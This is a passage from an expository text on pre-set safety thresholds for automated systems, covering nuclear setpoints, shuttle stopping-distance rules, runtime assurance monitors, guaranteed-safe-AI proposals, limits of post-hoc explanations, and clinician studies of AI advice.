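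The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's draft allowed engineers to use the root sum of squares only for errors that are statistically independent and that a normal distribution (the bell curve) adequately covers. If heat in the room made both drift and temperature error rise together in the example, engineers would first add them to get 2.3 bar. The total error would then rise to 3.01 bar, and the trip would have to come down to 96.9 bar. The draft also added drift over time. If an instrument drifts by up to 1 per cent in six months, the draft put its drift over a year at 2 per cent, whereas the root sum of squares would give 1.4 per cent.

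Engineers must also base their estimate of each random error on evidence. The industry standard that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission endorsed in 2021 requires a range that engineers can be 95 per cent confident contains at least 95 per cent of all such errors. Engineers test only some instruments on some occasions, and a small sample can show smaller errors than the whole population, so they must widen the range to allow for this. Where they have too little data for statistics, they must use a bounding value and document its basis.

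In its draft, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission used this rule to calculate the remaining risk. At most 5 per cent of errors fall outside the range, and half of those make the instrument trip early, so the chance that measurement error will carry the trippoint past the analytical limit is no more than 2.5 per cent. This figure excludes equipment failures and software faults. The Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the industry, objected that the draft was wrong to require a margin that permits only 2.5 per cent. The institute could dispute the proposed risk because it was a published number, and an operator who thinks it too strict or a neighbour of the plant who thinks it too lax can do the same before anything goes wrong.

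The calculation must also allow for the time a trip takes to have an effect. The draft's examples include the time a change in pressure takes to travel along the line to the sensor and the time a large valve takes to move. Suppose that in the worst case pressure in the vessel rises by 0.5 bar a second, and that two seconds pass between the trip and its effect. Pressure will rise another 1.0 bar in that time, so the trip must be set no higher than 96.5 bar. If the analysts already allowed for this delay when they chose 100 bar, the engineers record this and do not subtract the 1.0 bar again.

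Real analyses are longer. *NuScale Instrument Setpoint Methodology* (2018), from the reactor company NuScale Power, lists fifteen possible error terms for a single temperature trip. It assumes 30 months of drift (the 24 months between refuellings plus 25 per cent). It notes that the heat of an accident can commonly cause transmitter errors of 5 to 10 per cent, and it adds the accident effects in full as a bias. In a sample calculation for hot coolant, the analytical limit is 610 °F (321 °C) and the trip is set at 600 °F (316 °C).

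For a trip that depends on both the temperature and the pressure of steam, the company published the whole sum. The temperature error is 3.75 per cent, of which 1.00 is bias, and the pressure error is 1.87 per cent:

√((3.75 − 1.00)² + 1.87²) + 1.00 ≈ 4.3 per cent

Most of the other error values are trade secrets, which NuScale Power gave to the regulator but removed from the public version. As a result, the public can check the method, but only the regulator can verify most of the results.

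Technicians then have to check that the setpoint stays where the engineers put it. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's draft, they compare each measurement with the value they left at the last calibration. They investigate any change larger than expected, even one in the safe direction, because it may mean that the instrument is faulty or that the original analysis was wrong. The draft set the tolerance for these changes so that about one healthy instrument in twenty would raise a false alarm; a wider tolerance would hide real faults.

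These procedures grew out of mistakes. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, engineers had often allowed too little for drift and for changes in conditions. As a result, some plants may have run outside the values in their own technical specifications, and many older plants had set those values without any consistent formal analysis. The companies that ran the plants learned that written thresholds could be wrong after they set up formal programmes to evaluate their setpoints and found that the settings in their calibration procedures conflicted with engineering calculations.

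To set these criteria, engineers have to know why pressure rises, how fast, and what heat does to a transmitter. Pre-set criteria therefore depend on explanation too. The argument for them is that people should do the explaining before operation and for the whole range of conditions, so that the trip does not depend on anyone's account of a single event.

### How far the shuttle must be able to see

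Engineers can derive an authorisation condition for the shuttle in the same way. The limit is the end of the stretch of road that the sensors have confirmed clear. The shuttle may proceed only if it could still stop before that point, assuming the worst case for every uncertainty.

Suppose the brakes take 0.5 s to bite after the command. The shuttle travels v × 0.5 metres in that time at speed v. It then slows at a steady rate b, which takes v/b seconds at an average speed of v/2, so it covers another v²/2b metres. Finally, the sensors may overstate the clear distance by up to 3 m. The required distance is

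d = 0.5v + v²/2b + 3

With a guaranteed braking rate of 3 m/s² and 30 m of confirmed clear road, the rule gives these results:

| Speed | Delay | Braking | Sensing error | Required | May it proceed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 5.0 m | 16.7 m | 3.0 m | 24.7 m | Yes |
| 12 m/s (43 km/h) | 6.0 m | 24.0 m | 3.0 m | 33.0 m | No |

Going a fifth faster requires a third more road to stop, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. Engineers find the highest permitted speed by setting d to 30 and solving v² + 3v − 162 = 0, which gives about 11.3 m/s (41 km/h).

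The formula also gives the halting threshold. A shuttle moving at 10 m/s uses up the spare 5.3 m in about half a second. If its sensors haven't confirmed more clear road by then, it must brake. Its permission to drive on therefore has to be renewed every fraction of a second.

"Guaranteed" means that the shuttle has to achieve 3 m/s² even with worn brakes, a full load and a wet road. If fallen leaves cut its braking to 2 m/s², it needs 33 m to stop from 10 m/s and is not permitted to proceed. The operator can then exclude such roads from the operational design domain or lower the speed. At 2 m/s², the highest permitted speed with 30 m of clear road is about 9.4 m/s.

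The calculation uses only a distance and a bound on its error, not the classifier's score of 0.97. Engineers can check whether 3 m is the worst case by testing the sensors against measured distances. But the rule covers only what lies beyond the confirmed stretch, so it does not protect a child who runs out from behind a van 10 m ahead, within that stretch. Protecting her would require further assumptions about where people may be hidden and how fast they can move, and it may not be possible to specify these for an open street.

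### Runtime assurance

A shuttle needs something on board to enforce the conditions set in advance. Delseny and colleagues' design, in which a decision block can take control away from a neural network, belongs to a family of methods called *runtime assurance*. The best-known version is the *Simplex architecture*, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), Sha argued that engineers can safely use a complex program they cannot fully verify if a simple one they can verify is always able to take over. He gave the example of the Boeing 777, which had a new, sophisticated main flight controller and a secondary one that used the older, well-tried control laws of the 747.

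On the shuttle, the process might run ten times a second:

1. The untrusted controller, here the learned driving software, issues a command.
2. The runtime monitor reads the speed and the confirmed clear distance, preferably from sensors that the driving software does not use.
3. The monitor calculates the worst situation the shuttle could be in by the next check, whatever the driving software commands.
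4. If the backup controller could still stop the shuttle safely from that situation, the command goes through. Otherwise the monitor blocks it and switches to the backup.
5. The backup cuts the power and brakes until the shuttle stands still.
6. The driving software gets control back only when there is road to spare, so that the two controllers do not alternate several times a second.

The third step changes the threshold. At 10 m/s the shuttle needs 24.7 m to stop, but a monitor that waited until only 24.7 m remained could be too late, because the shuttle may be closer and faster by the next check. Suppose its motor can accelerate it by at most 1.5 m/s². In the tenth of a second between checks, it could travel 1.0 m and reach 10.15 m/s, at which point it would need 25.2 m to stop. The monitor therefore has to switch when about 26.3 m remains, 1.6 m sooner than if it checked continuously.

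The general condition for a safe switch is short. Let S be the set of all safe states of the system. Let R be the part of S from which the backup controller can keep the system safe indefinitely, without leaving R. Let Reach(x, Δ) be all the states that the system could get into from its present state x during the interval Δ before the next check, under any command at all. The switching rule is then

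keep the untrusted controller if Reach(x, Δ) ⊆ R; otherwise switch now.

The proof that this keeps the system safe goes one check at a time. The system starts in R, where every state is safe. If the rule lets the untrusted controller continue, the system is certain to stay in R up to and including the next check. If the rule switches to the backup, the system is still in R at that point, and the backup keeps it there.

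This proof does not require knowing how the untrusted controller works. Engineers need a bound on what the machine can physically do in a tenth of a second, and that bound is the same whether the controller is a neural network, a faulty program or a reckless driver. This is the main attraction for supporters of pre-set criteria, because they can limit a learned component without being able to explain it.

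The proof's assumptions are all about the rest of the system. The shuttle must start in a state from which it can stop. Its speed and distance readings must be within their stated errors, and its brakes must deliver 3 m/s². The monitor must finish its calculation on time, and the driving software must be unable to disable it. The confirmed stretch of road must stay clear. If any of these assumptions fails, the proof is still valid but no longer applies to the shuttle. But engineers can collect evidence for each assumption separately, such as by testing the brakes or the monitor's timing, which they cannot do for the millions of numbers inside the classifier.

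Runtime assurance also has drawbacks. Every safety margin enlarges the region in which the monitor will intervene. A shuttle that keeps stopping for shadows is of little use and may cause collisions behind it. Runtime assurance also needs a backup that works from every state in R. Braking is a simple backup for a shuttle, but an aircraft needs a different one.

The US Air Force began equipping its F-16 fighters with such a backup, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, in 2014. Hobbs and colleagues use it as a leading example in *Runtime Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2023). The untrusted controller here is the pilot, who may lose consciousness in a tight turn, become disoriented or fixate on a target. A computer continually predicts the path an automatic recovery would follow if it began immediately, and compares that path with a stored terrain map. When the path comes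 too close to the ground, the system rolls the aircraft level, pulls up at about five times the force of gravity and returns control to the pilot.

The designers ranked doing no harm first, staying out of the pilot's way second, and avoiding collisions third. Avoiding collisions came last because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose and would switch off a system that kept interrupting them. The designers therefore set the halting threshold as late as they safely could.

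In 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a hard turn and his F-16 went into a dive. His instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover, but the aircraft's automatic ground collision avoidance system pulled it up before the student could respond. By the early 2020s, the Air Force and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, had credited the system with saving at least ten pilots. They count these saves by reconstructing incidents, not by comparing similar fleets with and without the system, and both have an interest in a high number. Even so, a diving aircraft with an unconscious pilot would almost certainly have crashed without the system.

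The ground is an unusually easy hazard to set a threshold for. It does not move, surveyors have mapped it, and engineers know very well how an F-16 flies, so they can calculate both the limit and the recovery. The system does not protect against collisions with other aircraft. Its record is strong evidence that a system with a pre-set threshold can take control from an unreliable controller in time, but much weaker evidence that engineers can find an equally good threshold for a pedestrian crossing.

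### Guaranteed safe AI

The most ambitious proposal for pre-set criteria, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), extends the approach to AI systems in general. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, want developers to provide a quantitative guarantee of safety before deployment. They argue that testing alone cannot give one, because no set of tests covers every situation a capable system will meet.

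Their proposal has three parts. A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect the world, including what is uncertain. A *safety specification* is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be probabilistic, such as a proof that the probability of a given harm stays below some number.

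The shuttle's rule is a small example of all three, simple enough to check by hand. Its world model is the formula for stopping distance, which includes the 0.5 s delay, the braking rate and the 3 m sensing error. Its specification is that the shuttle must never pass the end of the confirmed clear road. The verifier's proof is the argument that the monitor always switches in time.

Dalrymple and colleagues do not expect the parts to be so simple elsewhere, and they describe a range of options for each, from no model or specification to fully formal ones. They also suggest that AI systems could help write the models and find the proofs. People would not need to trust the system that found a proof, because checking a proof is usually far easier than finding one. However, checking a proof does not show that the world model is accurate. A short program can confirm that each step follows from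 the last, but not that the brakes really achieve 3 m/s² on wet leaves.

The guarantee is therefore only as good as the world model and the specification, which Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge by stating it relative to both. Reactor engineers depend on their analytical limits in the same way, on a smaller scale, but they can measure a sensor's drift every two years and correct their figures. For an AI system that advises doctors or manages a power grid, the world model would have to cover how people respond to the system's actions, and Dalrymple and colleagues treat building such models as an unsolved research problem.

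## Whether explaining one decision reveals the limits of safe action

If nobody can write a full model of the world an AI system acts in, engineers might use explanations of its decisions to find its limits. For example, an engineer could ask why the shuttle drove on at 10 m/s and infer what it would do at 11 m/s. This works only if the explanation of one decision carries information about others. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) devised a mathematical test for this and proved that several of the most popular methods fail it unless the model is simple or the explanation comes with a further guarantee.

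### Two models with the same explanation

Suppose engineers replace the shuttle's classifier with a learned model that also takes speed as an input, and the operator keeps the rule that the shuttle may proceed if the score exceeds 0.95. In one scene, at 10 m/s, the model gives a score of 0.97. The engineers compute a *gradient explanation*, which measures how fast the score changes as each input changes. For speed it is −0.01 per m/s, so they would expect a score of 0.96 at 11 m/s, which is still enough to proceed.

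At least two models fit these facts. If x is the speed above 10 m/s, they could be, in the neighbourhood of 10 m/s,

model A: score = 0.97 − 0.01x

model B: score = 0.97 − 0.01x − 3x²

| Speed | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 0.970 | 0.970 |
| 10.05 m/s | 0.970 | 0.962 |
| 10.1 m/s | 0.969 | 0.939 |

At 10 m/s, the extra term in model B and its slope are both zero, so both models have the same score and the same explanation. But model B's score falls below 0.95 just above 10.08 m/s, and the shuttle brakes.

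It is more dangerous when the shuttle unexpectedly proceeds. A third model, with score 0.94 − 0.01x + 3x², holds the shuttle back at 10 m/s but lets it go at 10.1 m/s, where the score is 0.969. Its gradient explanation at 10 m/s is also −0.01, so an engineer would expect a faster shuttle to be even less likely to proceed.

### When an explanation is informative

Günther and colleagues start from what people already know about a model, which may be only that it belongs to some set of possible functions, such as all differentiable functions (those with a definite slope at every point). Seeing the score of 0.97 at 10 m/s rules out every function that gives a different score there. Seeing the explanation then rules out every remaining function that would have a different explanation. If it rules out none, the explanation is trivial. An explanation that only repeats the score is trivial, although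 it is perfectly faithful to the model.

Removing a few functions is not enough, because those that remain may still be able to do anything at other speeds. Günther and colleagues therefore call an explanation *informative* only if the remaining set is less complex than it was before. They measure this by *Rademacher complexity*, which is how well a set of functions can fit pure noise. Pick n inputs at random and toss a coin for each, labelling it +1 or −1. Then find the function in the set whose values best match the labels, and record how good the match is. The average over many draws and tosses is the complexity:

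R = average of [ the largest value, over all f in the set, of (1/n) Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ]

Here xᵢ is an input and σᵢ is its coin toss. With two inputs and functions that take values between −1 and 1, a set containing every such function can always match both tosses, so its complexity is 1. A set containing only constant functions matches perfectly when the two tosses agree and scores 0 when they differ, so its complexity is 0.5. A set containing one function has complexity 0, because that function cannot change with the tosses. An engineer would learn a good deal about the model's other outputs from an explanation that cut the first set down to the second, but nothing from one that removed a million functions and left a set that could still match every toss.

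Gradient explanations fail in this way for differentiable functions in general. The proof takes the function that best fits the coin tosses and changes it only in a tiny neighbourhood of the explained case, so that its slope there matches the explanation. Randomly drawn inputs almost never fall inside a small enough neighbourhood, so the altered function fits the tosses just as well. The complexity is therefore unchanged, and by this measure the explanation provides no information.

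The other methods fail for different sets of functions, and each has conditions under which it succeeds.

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions; polynomials of any degree | Functions with bounded slopes and curvature; cases where the slope is guaranteed to change slowly nearby |
| Counterfactual | All differentiable functions; trees of any depth | Shallow trees; any of these functions if the counterfactual is proven to be the nearest |
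| Shapley values | Decision trees of any depth | Shallow trees |
| Anchor | Decision trees of any depth, if the anchor has exceptions | Shallow trees; trees of any depth if the anchor has no exceptions |

The result for Shapley values, which divide credit for a score among the inputs, is more surprising than the one for gradients. Shapley values are calculated by averaging over a wide range of inputs, so a small local alteration to the model cannot produce the desired explanation. But they depend only on the model's average output and its outputs at points that share at least one input value with the explained case. A decision tree of unlimited depth can divide the remaining space finely enough to fit any labels assigned by coin toss without changing those quantities. Günther and colleagues extend the proof to models that add up a separate function of each input. Shapley values recover each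 function's contribution to such a model exactly, but they are still uninformative if the functions are arbitrarily deep trees.

An *anchor* is a rule that covers the explained case and others like it, with a figure for how often the model gives the same output when the rule holds. For the shuttle it might be "speed below 10.5 m/s and at least 400 lidar points from the far kerb", with the output "proceed" in 99 per cent of such cases. The other 1 per cent could lie anywhere in the range the rule covers, because a deep tree can change its output in any part of that range.

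For model B, a search for a counterfactual might correctly find that the shuttle would have braked at 10.5 m/s, although it would also have braked at 10.1 m/s. If the search had proved that 10.08 m/s was the nearest point at which the decision changes, engineers would know that the decision stays the same at every speed closer to the actual one. Günther and colleagues point out that practical programs search for a nearby case without guaranteeing that it is the nearest.

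### Guarantees that restore the information

Engineers can learn something from the slope if they also know how quickly it can change. Say the developer guarantees that the slope for speed never changes by more than β for each additional 1 m/s. Then at x above 10 m/s, with everything else the same, the score cannot be lower than

0.97 − 0.01x − βx²/2

| Guaranteed limit β | Score certain to stay above 0.95 up to |
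|---|---|
| 0 (a straight line) | 12 m/s |
| 0.02 | 11 m/s |
| 6 | 10.08 m/s |

The same explanation supports a prediction across a range of 2 m/s of extra speed or less than 0.2 m/s, depending on β. Model B is the worst case that a limit of 6 allows. Limiting the slope itself would also restrict how far the score could fall, but Günther and colleagues found that this is not enough to make the gradient informative, because the slope could still change abruptly right next to the explained case.

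The guarantee can be limited to part of the model. A developer could certify that the slope changes slowly for all speeds within 1 m/s of the explained case, and engineers could then rely on the explanation within that range. For decision trees, the guarantee can be a limit on depth. A tree of depth 3 has at most eight compartments, so learning how it behaves in one gives some information about the rest, while a tree of depth 20 can have more than a million.

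In each case, someone must establish a property of the model over a range of inputs before anyone can use the explanation to predict what the shuttle will do. This is much closer to setting a criterion in advance than to asking for a reason afterwards. The slope at 10 m/s is one number in the calculation, but β determines how far the answer can be trusted.

### How far the result reaches

Günther and colleagues assumed that every explanation was computed perfectly, so better software will not remove the problem. The result applies to engineers debugging their own model as much as to dishonest developers.

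The theorems concern only a single explanation at a single point. Günther and colleagues note that any number of uninformative explanations are still uninformative together, but they have no theory yet of how much a collection of informative ones reveals. They wrote mainly about tabular data, meaning rows of numbers such as a patient's readings. The mathematics also covers images, but they did not study its implications for them. The test gives a yes or no answer and does not measure how much information an explanation carries, so it cannot be used to determine which values of β would be good enough for a shuttle.

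The negative results also concern worst-case sets of functions. A person who knows only that a model is differentiable learns nothing from its slope, but the slope of a particular model need not be misleading. For model A, it gives exactly the right prediction.

One objection is that a local explanation is only supposed to account for one decision, so it is unfair to ask what it reveals about others. Günther and colleagues reply that the methods probe the model at other inputs to produce their explanations, so the explanations ought to reflect what the model does there. If the objection holds, an explanation of one past decision cannot supply the limits for authorising and halting actions, because those limits must cover cases that have not happened yet.

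### Other impossibility results

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a related result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* about methods that divide credit among inputs, including Shapley values. It applies when the shares add up to the difference between the model's score and its average score, and the explanation of two models added together is the sum of their explanations. Under these methods, a model can behave in almost any way near the explained case and still receive any given attribution.

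Suppose a model's only input is speed, and its score is 0.97 at 10 m/s and averages 0.80 over the speeds in its training data. The attribution must then assign speed the whole difference, 0.17, whatever the shape of the function. The score could be rising or falling with speed at 10 m/s, so an operator cannot tell from the attribution whether slowing down would make the shuttle more likely to proceed. Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that someone with only the attribution can do no better than guess which of the two kinds of model produced it.

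*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) examines a different problem, which arises when inputs carry much the same information. The shuttle's camera and lidar, for example, both detect the kerb. If engineers train the model twice, one version may rely more on the camera and the other more on the lidar, with equally good test results. A faithful ranking of the inputs would then differ between the two versions, while a stable ranking would stay the same. Any ranking that has to place one input above the other therefore cannot be both faithful and stable. The central proof takes four lines, and a computer program can check a version of the theorem.

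An assessor who approved the shuttle because its model relied mainly on lidar should therefore not expect the same of the model after its next round of training, even if the test results do not change. But this impossibility concerns comparisons between models, so it does not prevent an engineer from finding a fault in the exact version on the road.

### Real models are not arbitrary functions

Defenders of post hoc explanation can reply that nobody trains a shuttle to change its decision at 10.1 m/s. Günther and colleagues themselves cite work showing that image classifiers can be accurate and still have low curvature. They also cite findings that people can often interpret the gradients of networks trained to withstand small disturbances, while those of ordinary networks tend to look like noise. In the experiment that Hatherley and colleagues described, explanations helped people predict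 how a model's output would change, which suggests that some models in use are regular enough for explanations to be informative.

This is a good reply to the claim that explanations are always worthless, but it does not establish that a particular model is well behaved. A single sticker made a Tesla misread a speed limit. According to *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026), even networks trained for robustness may be provably safe only against changes to a few pixels in complex image tasks. A developer who relies on the reply should have to show that the shuttle's own model changes slowly enough over the conditions in which it will drive. Engineers can then calculate limits from it, as they did with β. If the developer cannot show this, a sensible-looking explanation is no evidence that the model changes slowly enough.

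### Using models that people can read

Cynthia Rudin argued that an explanation simpler than its model must be wrong somewhere. She therefore wants developers to use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. An assessor can read an interpretable model's rules and check them before deployment. For example, a small decision tree for the shuttle might first test whether the clear road is shorter than 25 m and then whether the speed is above 11 m/s. Those numbers are its halting thresholds, so an assessor can check whether 25 m is enough without having to infer the threshold from a series of decisions.

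The usual objection to simple models is that they are less accurate. Supporters of post hoc methods argue that, because these methods work on any model, developers can get an explanation without giving up accuracy. Rudin denies that there is generally such a trade-off, particularly where the inputs are already meaningful quantities. A ventilator model, for example, receives breathing rates and pressures, and clinicians could plausibly write or check a short set of rules for those. But a camera produces pixels, and nobody knows how to find a pedestrian with a short series of readable tests on individual pixels. A decision tree deep enough to attempt it would be far too large for anyone to read.

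Engineers can combine the two by using a neural network for perception and a readable rule for the decision. The shuttle's stopping-distance rule fits this design if a learned component supplies the clear distance. Engineers would still have to measure that component's errors.

Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, thinks Rudin's advice no longer fits much of what institutions use, because "One cannot replace an LLM [large language model] with a decision tree". He proposes a similar division of labour, in which experts would draw up a Bayesian network, a graph of variables and the probabilities linking them, before the system runs. For a state benefit claim, the language model would read the documents and propose values for income, residency and so on. The Bayesian network would work out eligibility and return inconsistent values for another look. An applicant could challenge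 a particular link in the graph, whereas challenging a post hoc explanation, in Leonelli's view, means challenging only an approximation of the model.

Leonelli acknowledges that converting text to variables is the least certain part of the design. If the language model misread the applicant's income, the network would detect the mistake only if the wrong figure conflicted with other information. Otherwise the calculation would be fully readable but its result would be wrong. Leonelli has set out an architecture and a research agenda, so there are no error rates yet to compare with those of a language model working alone.

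### Explanations that carry a proof

A different approach keeps the opaque model and requires a proof with each explanation. An *abductive explanation* is a set of inputs that guarantees the model's output as long as those inputs keep their present values, whatever the others do within a stated range. Write x for the present case, Ω for the range of permitted changes, and X for the set of inputs that stay fixed. The model f must then satisfy

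for every x′ in Ω: if x′ᵢ = xᵢ for all i in X, then f(x′) gives the same decision as f(x)

The set of all inputs satisfies this trivially, so researchers look for a *minimal* set, one that loses the guarantee if any member is removed. The basic method starts with every input fixed at its present value and frees them one at a time. At each step, a program called a verifier determines whether any permitted values of the freed inputs could change the decision. If so, the input just freed is fixed again and becomes part of the explanation; otherwise it stays free.

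Take a toy model that combines the shuttle's lidar, camera and radar. Each sensor gives a reading from 0 (blocked) to 1 (clear), and all three now read 1. The shuttle proceeds if

0.5 × lidar + 0.25 × camera + 0.25 × radar

is more than 0.4. At the moment it is 1. The lowest possible score comes from setting every freed sensor to 0.

| Input tested | Inputs free during the test | Lowest possible score | Result |
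|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Camera | 0.75 | Camera stays free |
| Radar | Camera, radar | 0.50 | Radar stays free |
| Lidar | Camera, radar, lidar | 0 | Lidar must be fixed |

The explanation is the lidar alone, because while it reads 1, the shuttle will proceed whatever the other two sensors read. If the verifier starts with the lidar instead, freeing it lowers the minimum only to 0.50, so it stays free. Freeing either the camera or the radar as well would lower the minimum to 0.25, so both have to be fixed, and they form the second explanation. Both explanations are correct and minimal, although the second contains twice as many inputs. The verifier cannot test each input separately and then free all those that passed. In this example, the lidar and the camera each pass alone, but freeing both can stop the shuttle.

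One way to check whether an input could change a neural network's decision is to calculate the lowest and highest value that each unit can take, layer by layer. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a small network whose three inputs are 0, 1 and 1. The network gives class 1 a score of 15 and class 2 a score of 46, so it chooses class 2. Suppose the first input can take any value from 0 to 1 while the other two stay fixed. The first hidden unit adds twice the first input, twice the second and once the third, so its value must lie between 3 and 5. Calculating ranges in this way through to the output puts class 1 between 15 and 22 and class 2 between 46 and 55. These ranges don't overlap, which proves that changing the first input within its range cannot change the choice.

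Calculated ranges are often wider than the real ones, and the excess tends to grow with network depth. If the calculated ranges overlap, verification may not show whether the decision can really change. Exact methods avoid this, but in the worst case their running time grows exponentially with network size. An image with a thousand pixels may also need a thousand tests.

### The networks that proofs can handle

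Bassan and colleagues reduce the work by merging network units that behave alike. They prove the explanation on the smaller network, whose output ranges are certain to contain the original's outputs, and restore detail only where the proof fails. For images of traffic signs, this cut the average time for one explanation from about six and a half hours to just under three. The Anchors method took a fraction of a second on the same images, but only 17 per cent of its explanations guaranteed the output. The figure was 25 per cent for images of handwritten digits and 3 per cent for images of everyday objects.

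Fully minimal explanations had been practical mainly for networks with tens of ReLUs, the simple units that pass on a positive number and replace a negative one with zero. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, produced explanations for a network with about 230,000 ReLUs by accepting that the verifier will sometimes run out of time. Their method sorts input features, such as pixels, into those it has proved irrelevant, those it has shown can change the output, and those it could not decide. This is more accurate than treating every undecided feature as important, but the explanation is minimal only relative to what that verifier can prove.

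Boumazouza and colleagues, some of whom work at Airbus, free inputs in batches and allow for their combined effect. They tested the method on a compact image network with five convolutional layers and two linear ones, on which exact methods ran out of time or memory. The main search took about 32 minutes per image on a powerful graphics processor. It freed an average of 476 of the 1,024 pixels, leaving more than half the picture as the explanation. The method took seconds on smaller traffic-sign networks, but those recognised only ten types of sign and misclassified 10 to 14 per cent of signs.

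Other recent methods run faster or handle larger networks by proving something narrower. In *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026), explanations for several deeper image networks take less than 70 seconds, but the guarantee covers only a switch to one chosen alternative output. *OPTIMUS-Prime* (2026) gives guarantees about concepts a network has learned, such as stripes or a kerb, rather than single pixels. Its proofs require the part of the network under study to be linear with bounded inputs, and a single unit may mix several concepts.

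For transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, proofs cover much less. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) describes how researchers made a trained model the size of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, easier to check, partly by replacing some of its parts with short programs. They then verified a three-connection circuit that closes quotation marks, over a declared set of 1,280 prompts. They do not claim to have verified the whole model.

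Even 70 seconds is too long for a shuttle that reaches its crossing in three seconds. Engineers could instead compute proofs for thousands of recorded scenes before deployment. But each proof would cover only a small region around one scene, and the shuttle would spend most of its time in situations that no proof covers.

### What the proofs leave open

In the experiment that took 32 minutes per image, Boumazouza and colleagues allowed each colour value to change by at most 2 steps out of 255, a difference that most people would not notice. The proof guarantees that faint noise in the freed pixels will not change the label. A pedestrian stepping off the kerb changes the picture far more than that, so the proof does not show how the network will respond.

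A proof that the output will stay the same also does not show that the output is right. If the shuttle's model scored a crossing "clear" while a man in a pale coat was standing on it, a verifier might well prove that no small change in the background pixels would alter the score, and that proof would be valid even though the shuttle would hit the man.

The toy model has the same fault. Its shorter explanation proves that the shuttle will proceed whenever the lidar reads clear, even if the camera and the radar both read blocked. An engineer who understood this would keep the shuttle in the depot, so the proof is useful. But her standard, that one sensor should not overrule two others that report an obstacle, appears in neither the model nor the proof. Leonelli likewise criticises post hoc methods in general for identifying the inputs that influenced an output without establishing whether the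 output meets any explicit standard.

A verifier can check any property expressed mathematically, so in principle it could check safety. Engineers would have to replace "the decision stays the same" with something like "the score never exceeds 0.95 when a person is on the crossing", and widen the permitted changes from faint noise to every scene the shuttle might encounter. Someone would first have to define "a person on the crossing" in terms of pixels and lidar points.

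## Whether explanations help people stop a system in time

A remote operator who sees a man on the crossing needs to notice that the shuttle is about to drive on regardless, and stop it. She can do this without a definition of him in pixels. Supporters of post hoc explanation claim that an operator who can see why a system is acting will override it when it is wrong and leave it alone when it is right. This is a prediction about what people will do, so researchers can test it directly.

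### Why a single score can mislead

Suppose the shuttle decides to proceed 1,000 times, and 950 of those decisions are right. An operator who never presses the stop button is right 95 per cent of the time, although he lets all 50 wrong decisions through. A second operator stops 40 of the 50 but also stops the shuttle 48 times when the road is clear, so she is right 94.2 per cent of the time. If the company compares only their overall accuracy, it will prefer the first operator, even though the second prevented four-fifths of the dangerous actions.

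An explanation helps people halt a system only if it widens the gap between how often they stop wrong actions and how often they stop right ones. Counting only the wrong actions they stop is not enough, because an operator who stops every action will catch all the wrong ones.

Some experiments cannot show whether explanations help people reject wrong advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a pilot in which all the diagnostic advice was correct. Anything that made participants more likely to agree with the advice would have raised their scores, including an explanation that would also have persuaded them to accept wrong advice. The researchers acknowledge that agreeing with incorrect advice has different implications.

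### What doctors do with wrong advice

*Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, from the University of Michigan, describes an experiment that did include wrong advice. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 American hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Without AI, they were right 73.0 per cent of the time. They then saw predictions from a standard model and from a systematically biased one, and about half of them also saw image explanations.

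| Model | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Explanations recovered only about 2 of the 11 percentage points of diagnostic accuracy that clinicians lost when they used the biased model. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the improvement runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the experiment does not rule out a useful effect or a harmful one. Jabbour commented that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. The clinicians only gave diagnoses and did not have to stop a system.

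Those participants took part in 2022 and early 2023, and language models can now generate written explanations for their answers. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested such explanations on 101 American radiologists. Each diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and at least one scan, with no upper time limit. One group worked alone. The others had help from GPT-4, a model from 2023, which gave either a plain answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief justifications, or step-by-step reasoning towards a single diagnosis.

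The radiologists given step-by-step reasoning did best, at 12.2 percentage points above those who worked alone and 7.2 above those given a plain answer. Spitzer and colleagues also counted how often the radiologists' diagnoses matched the model's when the model was right and when it was wrong. They counted cases with correct and incorrect explanations separately, so the results below are given as ranges.

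| What the radiologists saw | Matched a correct diagnosis | Matched a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors find and correct the model's errors. Their figures show this advantage over the list of five possible diagnoses, which they suspect made radiologists less likely to think of a sixth. They do not show it over the plain answer, because radiologists accepted wrong diagnoses about equally often in both formats. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were more willing to accept correct diagnoses, and the model was right more often in that format (80 per cent of cases against 75). Both differences benefit patients, but they would not help an operator who has to catch wrong decisions.

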